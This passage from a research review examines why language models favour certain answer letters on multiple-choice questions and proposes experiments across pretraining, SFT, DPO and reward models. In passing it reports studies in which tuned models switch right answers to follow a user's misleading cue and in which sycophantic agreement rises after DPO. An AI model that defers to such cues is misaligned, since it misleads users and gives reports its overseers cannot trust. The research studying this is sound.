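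Wong and colleagues trained a probe on science questions to predict whether each option was correct from the model's activations at the line break after it. Without retraining, the probe also picked out the right option in nearly every question about colours. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) found attention heads that attend strongly to the line break after the right option. Setting these heads to zero made Llama 3.1 8B's answers nearly random.

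However, a correct-answer feature cannot work in every prompt, because each position can draw only on earlier ones. If the question comes after the options, the network processes each option without the information needed to identify the correct one. The same problem arises if the right choice depends on a later option, as when a prompt asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors.

An informal analysis from 2026 tested prompts that put the options before the question. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 91.8% with the options first and 98.6% with the question first. In three combinations of Llama 3 model and question type, nearly the same attention heads contributed most to the right answer in both orders. The analysis concludes that a correct-answer feature cannot be the main mechanism.

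This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The analysis examined heads only where a model scored at least 90% in both orders, which selects the cases where early judgements matter least. On another set of questions, the same 70B model's score fell from 80.8% to 44.4% when the options came first. Even if the final heads are the same in both orders, they could read different information in each.

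Experiments that interfere with the options suggest that early judgements matter when the model can make them. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) stopped the options from drawing on a passage that came before them, and average accuracy fell by 26.8 points to 42.5%. Wong and colleagues swapped the correctness scores of a right and a wrong option. This moved the logit of the wrong option's letter 75% to 87% of the way to the value it would have had as the right answer in Llama 3.2 3B, and 38% to 45% of the way in Qwen3-8B. They suggest that the score may help route the chosen option to its label. Models probably use such scores when they are available and rely on other information otherwise.

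### Answers that the state contains but the model does not give

If a letter offset often overrode a right answer, that answer should still be readable from the model's internal state. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained one probe to read the right answer from the state at the end of the prompt and another to read the answer the model would give.

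On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the probe for the right answer beat Qwen2.5 7B by 21.3 points and Llama 3.1 8B by 19.6. On MMLU's science and mathematics questions, it beat both by only 0.2 points. The probe learns a separate constant for each option, so it could have corrected a fixed letter offset. The small gain on MMLU suggests that such an offset rarely turns a right answer into a wrong one on these questions. The models could still prefer certain letters, because a letter preference can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged.

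The large gap on TruthfulQA seems to have another cause. Park and colleagues adjusted the internal state so that the model's choice matched the probe's prediction of the right answer, which raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5%. The adjustment was mostly unrelated to the output directions of the labels. An adjustment learned on questions labelled 1–4 also helped on questions labelled A–C, which would not be explained if it simply made the model favour particular labels.

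### What a location implies about the origin

A constant increase in one letter's score at the output could come from either token frequency or tuning on answer letters. The other words that the same component promotes may help to show which. A vector that raises "an" and "another" along with A suggests an effect of ordinary English, while one that raises only D would fit an uneven answer key better. Models have also acquired a late-layer direction through subliminal learning, which shows that later training can create this kind of constant effect too.

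If the model attends more to one answer position, the cause could be training data in which correct answers cluster at that position, or a general tendency to attend more to the start of a text.

Weak binding explains when a bias appears, but not which letter it favours. If the content has little influence and all the offsets are zero, nothing makes the model favour C over B. Weak binding could also explain why removing an estimated letter prior spread the answers more evenly across the letters but left almost as many of them dependent on the order of the options.

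Finding a component is not enough to tell which training stage produced it, because every stage can change the same weights. The push in GPT-2 and the heads in Llama 2 7B can be traced to pretraining only because those are base models. Choi and colleagues examined Llama 3 8B Instruct after all its training, so its lean towards D could have come from any stage.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested checkpoints of the Olmo 7B base model on the colour questions. Its accuracy rose from near-random to near-perfect between 80,000 and 100,000 steps of pretraining. The gaps between the letters' logits were still small at that point and kept growing as training continued.

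## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

The five explanations predict different results. The table shows what we should see in a model where only one of them is true. "Balanced retraining" means repeating SFT or preference tuning with data that gives no letter an advantage.

| Explanation | Is the bias in the base model? | When does it jump? | Does it follow the letter when labels change? | Does it change with the leading space? | Does it vanish after balanced retraining? |
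|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining frequency | Yes | During pretraining | Yes, and it favours common symbols | Somewhat, because the two forms differ in frequency | No, though balanced SFT may weaken it |
| Tokenizer asymmetry | Yes | During pretraining | Yes, if the token form stays the same | Yes | No, though balanced SFT may weaken it |
| SFT or synthetic answer keys | No, or it favours another letter | At SFT, or at RLVR if those keys are uneven | It may follow the letter, the place or both | Only if the training answers used one form | Yes, after balanced SFT |
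| Preference tuning | No, or it favours another letter | At preference tuning | It may follow the letter, the place or both | Only if the training responses used one form | Yes, after balanced preference tuning |
| Sharpening of an inherited bias | Yes, but weaker | At preference tuning, and only in the probabilities | As in the base model | As in the base model | No |

No single column can tell all five explanations apart. For example, a bias in the base model counts against both tuning explanations, but the other three all predict it. Some explanations also predict which letters a model will favour or avoid. Ordinary word frequency should favour A, while answer keys written by models should make a tuned model avoid D, which *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* found to be rare in such keys.

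Real models may combine several causes, so the experiments need to measure how much each one contributes.

### Follow the letter prior through training

The first experiment measures the letter prior at every released checkpoint of an open model. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists suitable model series, including OLMo 2 in four sizes, OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tülu 3 8B. Each has separate checkpoints after SFT and after DPO.

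We can separate the effect of an answer's letter from the effect of its place by rotating the option texts through the four places and, for each rotation, also rotating the letters. This gives 16 prompts per question, in which every text appears exactly once with each combination of letter and place. In the additive model, content and place then contribute equally to each letter's average log-probability, so differences between these averages reflect only the letter. Averaging by place isolates the effect of place in the same way.

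Using only the original list and its reverse would take less compute but would be misleading. Ok and colleagues show that combining these two orders cancels a preference that declines steadily from A to D, but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones. On four-option benchmarks, the remaining preference had on average about half the spread of the models' full preference.

The base and tuned models must also receive the same input. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ensured this by running each base model with the tokenizer of its instruction-tuned version, so the prompts were identical to the byte and only the weights differed. The researchers asked the models for a single letter and added its probabilities with and without a leading space.

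Gupta and colleagues studied misleading cues, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. With these cues, the OLMo 2 7B base model switched 5.3% of its right answers to the wrong answer the cue suggested. After SFT, the model switched 57.7%, the largest change between any two released stages.

Gupta and colleagues tested five model families, and in four of them the base model rarely followed the cues. The exception was Qwen2.5 7B, whose base model followed them about one and a half times as often as the tuned version. The researchers note that Qwen's developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. A letter preference in a Qwen base model could therefore come from another model's post-training, so it would not prove that letter frequency was the cause.

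Chat templates, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, complicate comparisons between training stages even when the prompts are identical. A base model has had little or no training on these markers, while a tuned model may behave unusually without them. Nguyen tested tuned models with and without the template, and in three of them a preference for the word "heads" appeared when the template was added. A study of letter bias should test every stage in plain text and also test the stages from SFT onwards in the chat format. If the bias jumps only in the chat format, the template may be responsible.

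Changes in accuracy are another confound. Meaningless questions, such as those in NonsenseQA, help because no model can get better at them as long as the prompt contains no solved examples. The study should also include real questions and report accuracy, flip rate and skew at each checkpoint.

We can test for sharpening with the same data by taking the logarithm of each letter's prior and subtracting the average of the four logarithms. Sharpening multiplies all four results by the same number, so plotting the values after DPO against those before it should give a straight line through the origin with a slope above one. If a letter goes from below average to above average, sharpening cannot be the whole explanation.

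If a strong prior first appeared at supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the form of the answer had not changed, letter frequency and the tokenizer would not be enough to explain that model's prior. If the prior stayed the same from the base model to the final release, that would rule out both tuning explanations.

A model's internal preferences can change even when its output barely does. Nguyen applied the output step to the internal state at each layer of OLMo 3.1 32B. In the base model, the preference for harmless tasks reached 0.31 in the later layers, on a scale where zero is neutral, but the final layers reduced it to 0.10. SFT removed most of this internal preference, while the output barely changed. After DPO, the preference peaked at about 0.60 inside the network and was still 0.40 at the output.

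Researchers have already tracked several other biases in this way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at DPO. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that age bias in hiring decisions worsened at SFT in the OLMo 3 series and hardly changed afterwards. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* measured social bias every 200 steps during RLVR. These biases change at different stages, so we can't infer from them when a letter preference appears.

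### Cross the labels with their tokens

The second experiment tests every combination of three settings (a factorial design). The labels are A to D, four letters with more similar frequencies (such as R, S, N and L), or the numbers 1 to 4. In the option list, the labels either have a leading space or do not. The readout scores either the bare label after a separate space or the space and label together. Running each of these 12 combinations with the 16 arrangements of texts and labels takes 192 prompts per question.

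How a label is written in the list determines whether the listed label and the answer are the same token. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, puts a space before each listed label to make them match. If researchers changed only the answer form, they would also change whether it matched the list, and could not tell which change had affected the bias.

Suppose A leads D by 0.8 logits when the readout scores the space and letter together, but by 0.2 when it scores the bare letter. If the list is the same in both cases, the difference of 0.6 must come from the form of the answer. When the options are labelled with numbers instead of letters, Llama 3.1's tokenizer produces the same input either way, so any difference there would point to a programming error.

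If A's lead is the same in every form of the letter, tokenizer asymmetry is not the cause. If the first option keeps the same advantage under every set of labels and in every arrangement, the model has a position preference, which neither letter frequency nor the tokenizer explains. If the advantage stays with A when A moves to other positions, but disappears when the labels are less common letters, letter frequency becomes a more likely cause.

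Frequency and tokenization are hard to separate completely when a label shares its token with a common word. OLMo 3's pretraining data is public, so researchers could count each form of each letter in it, both overall and after "Answer:", and calculate the lead that frequency predicts, λ log(*f*₁/*f*₂). If frequency explains the bias, a single value of λ should roughly fit all the letters and forms when the model is equally unsure.

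Parts of this experiment have been done. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the labels, including the switch from B to I. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed the token forms but did not measure letter bias. For Llama 3.1 8B, scoring the space and letter together raised accuracy most when the options came before the question, from 44.5% to 48.0%. Accuracy was also lowest in that format. We would expect this if the offset depended on the token form.

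### Repeat DPO with different letters in the data

Measuring checkpoints can show when the preference appears, but not which data caused it. The third experiment therefore starts from one SFT checkpoint and repeats DPO with four versions of the preference data:

- The original data, unchanged.
- The same data without responses that consist only of a letter, with other pairs added to keep the size the same.
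- A balanced version, in which each letter is chosen as often as it is rejected.
- A skewed version, in which one letter is chosen much more often than it is rejected.

The balanced version should keep the content of the pairs. Researchers could shuffle the options in each multiple-choice prompt and update the letters in both responses to match, which would balance the positions as well as the letters. The skewed version needs two variants, one that favours the letter C wherever it appears and one that favours the third position whatever its label.

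OLMo 3 is a good starting point because its developers released the data for each stage of post-training (*Olmo 3*, 2025). *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 259,922 preference pairs in the Instruct model's data. Its experiments load the tokenizer and chat template stored with the SFT checkpoint, which prevents accidental format changes between stages. *WildTrace* (2026) gives a complete recipe for repeating DPO on OLMo 3 7B: one pass through the data on eight GPUs, in batches of 32, with a learning rate of 0.000001 and β = 5.

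The size of the expected effect depends on β. In the earlier example, where A was chosen in 60% of its pairs, A could gain up to 4.1 logits with β = 0.1. With β = 5, it could gain only 0.08 logits, enough to move a letter from 25% to about 26.5%. Values this high are usually used with a version of DPO that averages over the tokens in a response, which changes the calculation much less for single letters than for long responses. Researchers should therefore train on the skewed data with several values of β, because a null result at one value might only mean that β was too high.

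If the jump in letter preference disappears with balanced data but remains with the original data, the letters in the preference data are a cause. If it also disappears when the bare-letter responses are removed, those responses are probably responsible. If it is equally large with all three datasets, direct training on letters cannot explain it, and sharpening or an indirect effect is more likely.

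One such indirect effect is subliminal learning, which balancing the letters would not remove. To test for it, researchers could keep the prompts the same and have models with different letter preferences write the chosen responses. If the trained model's preference depends on which model wrote the responses, even when the letters are balanced, subliminal learning is a likely cause.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) made nearly this comparison of preference data, applying DPO to one OLMo 2 7B SFT checkpoint with five existing datasets. Accuracy on MMLU started at 60.6% and stayed between 60.6% and 61.1%, so a change in accuracy would be unlikely to explain any shift in letter preference there. But accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by up to 7.3 points.

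*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* did the same with two parts of the OLMo 3 data, each with 125,000 pairs. The pairs in one part contrast a stronger and a weaker model, and GPT-4.1 judged the pairs in the other. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the contrast pairs alone. Neither comparison measured letter bias.

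This experiment cannot test the SFT explanation, because every run starts after SFT. To test it, researchers would have to repeat SFT from the base model with the options shuffled in every multiple-choice example. This is a larger job, since the OLMo 3 Instruct data contains about 2.15 million SFT examples.

### Compare the reward model with the model it trains

The fourth experiment would test whether a reward model's letter preference predicts that of the language model trained with it. Researchers would give the reward model a meaningless question, score each bare letter as a response, and average the scores over the 16 arrangements. They would then train a language model with that reward model and measure how the language model's letter prior changed.

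The scoring method comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used ten reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as a response to a question asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. More frequent words tended to get higher scores. After controlling for how positive the words were, this relationship was significant in five of the ten models for that question, and in eight when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The researchers suggest that word frequencies from pretraining may affect the rewards. If so, a reward model could score A above the other letters even if its preference data was balanced.

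By the earlier formula, the gap between two letters' logits should change by their difference in reward divided by β. Four letters give only three independent differences, so a test should use many more labels, such as all 26 letters in varying groups of four.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe how to calculate an implicit reward from two checkpoints, even when there is no separate reward model. The implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, plus a constant for each prompt. It can describe what DPO changed, but it cannot test the cause because it is calculated from the change it would have to predict, so the experiment needs a separate reward model.

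The experiment also needs to rule out the possibility that a reward model and a language model from the same family both favour A because they share a base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data, and the two still differed in which words they favoured. The gap was widest at the start of training, and it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to overcome it.

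Researchers can separate these possibilities by training a Llama model with a Qwen-based reward model, and a Qwen model with a Llama-based one. If the favoured letter depends on the reward model, that would support preference tuning as the cause, but if it depends on the base model instead, that would count against it.

Fein and colleagues have done the first half of this experiment on five reward models, though the responses included the option's text and the letters stayed in order. They also identified directions in a reward model's internal state that represent the position of the selected answer, and removed them before calculating the reward. This cut DeBERTa's spread in accuracy across positions on MMLU from 15.0 points to 7.7, but had almost no effect on Skywork-Llama-8B.

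Training two copies of a language model, one with the original DeBERTa reward and one with the corrected reward, would show whether the reward's bias carries over to the language model. If both copies developed the same letter preference, the part of the bias that the correction removed could not be the cause.

### How many questions and training runs?

Small samples can detect only large preferences. Suppose a letter's share is 25% in one condition and 30% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs

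*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.25 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.70] / 0.05² ≈ 1,250 independent questions.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the significance level and the power. The same formula gives the numbers for other changes:

| Change in a letter's share | Change in its logit | Questions per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 27% | 0.10 | about 7,550 |
| 25% to 30% | 0.25 | about 1,250 |
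| 25% to 35% | 0.48 | about 330 |

Chauhan's 50 questions were enough to notice that one letter made up 44% of the answers, but far too few to detect a share of 30%. The 1,000 questions in NonsenseQA, from Nowak and colleagues, would give about 71% power to detect a change from 25% to 30%. Testing all four letters separately requires a stricter significance threshold, which raises the number of questions needed from 1,250 to about 1,770.

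The model's answers to the 16 arrangements of one question are related, so the arrangements do not count as 16 independent questions. Nguyen had a similar problem with 400 prompts built from only ten harmless and ten harmful tasks, and calculated the errors by task rather than by prompt.

Using the same questions at every checkpoint can reduce the number needed. If only 15% of the questions switch to or away from the letter between two checkpoints, about 470 questions are enough to detect a change of five points.

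More questions cannot compensate for too few training runs. Two runs on the same data can produce different models if they use different random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the examples. If a letter's share varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each version of the data gets three runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 4 × √(2/3), or 3.3 points. A 5-point effect would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero, however many questions the researchers used. The DPO experiment should begin with several runs on the unchanged data to measure this variation.

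### What is possible for Llama and Qwen

The preference data for the official Llama and Qwen models is not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the models' preference tuning with the answer letters balanced.

Tülu 3 8B can help separate the effects of pretraining and post-training because it starts from the same base model as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and has public checkpoints after SFT and DPO. If both tuned models favoured the same letter as the base model, pretraining would be the simplest explanation. If the two tuned models favoured different letters, post-training would have to explain at least part of the difference.

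Researchers could also give Llama and Qwen base models identical post-training with open data. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* already does nearly this for Qwen3, training it on OLMo 3's SFT data and then on one of several preference datasets. If the two families still favoured different letters after the same training, the difference must come from their base models or from how those models responded to the data. If the difference disappeared, the developers' own post-training would be the likelier source, but the experiment would not show which stage or examples were responsible.
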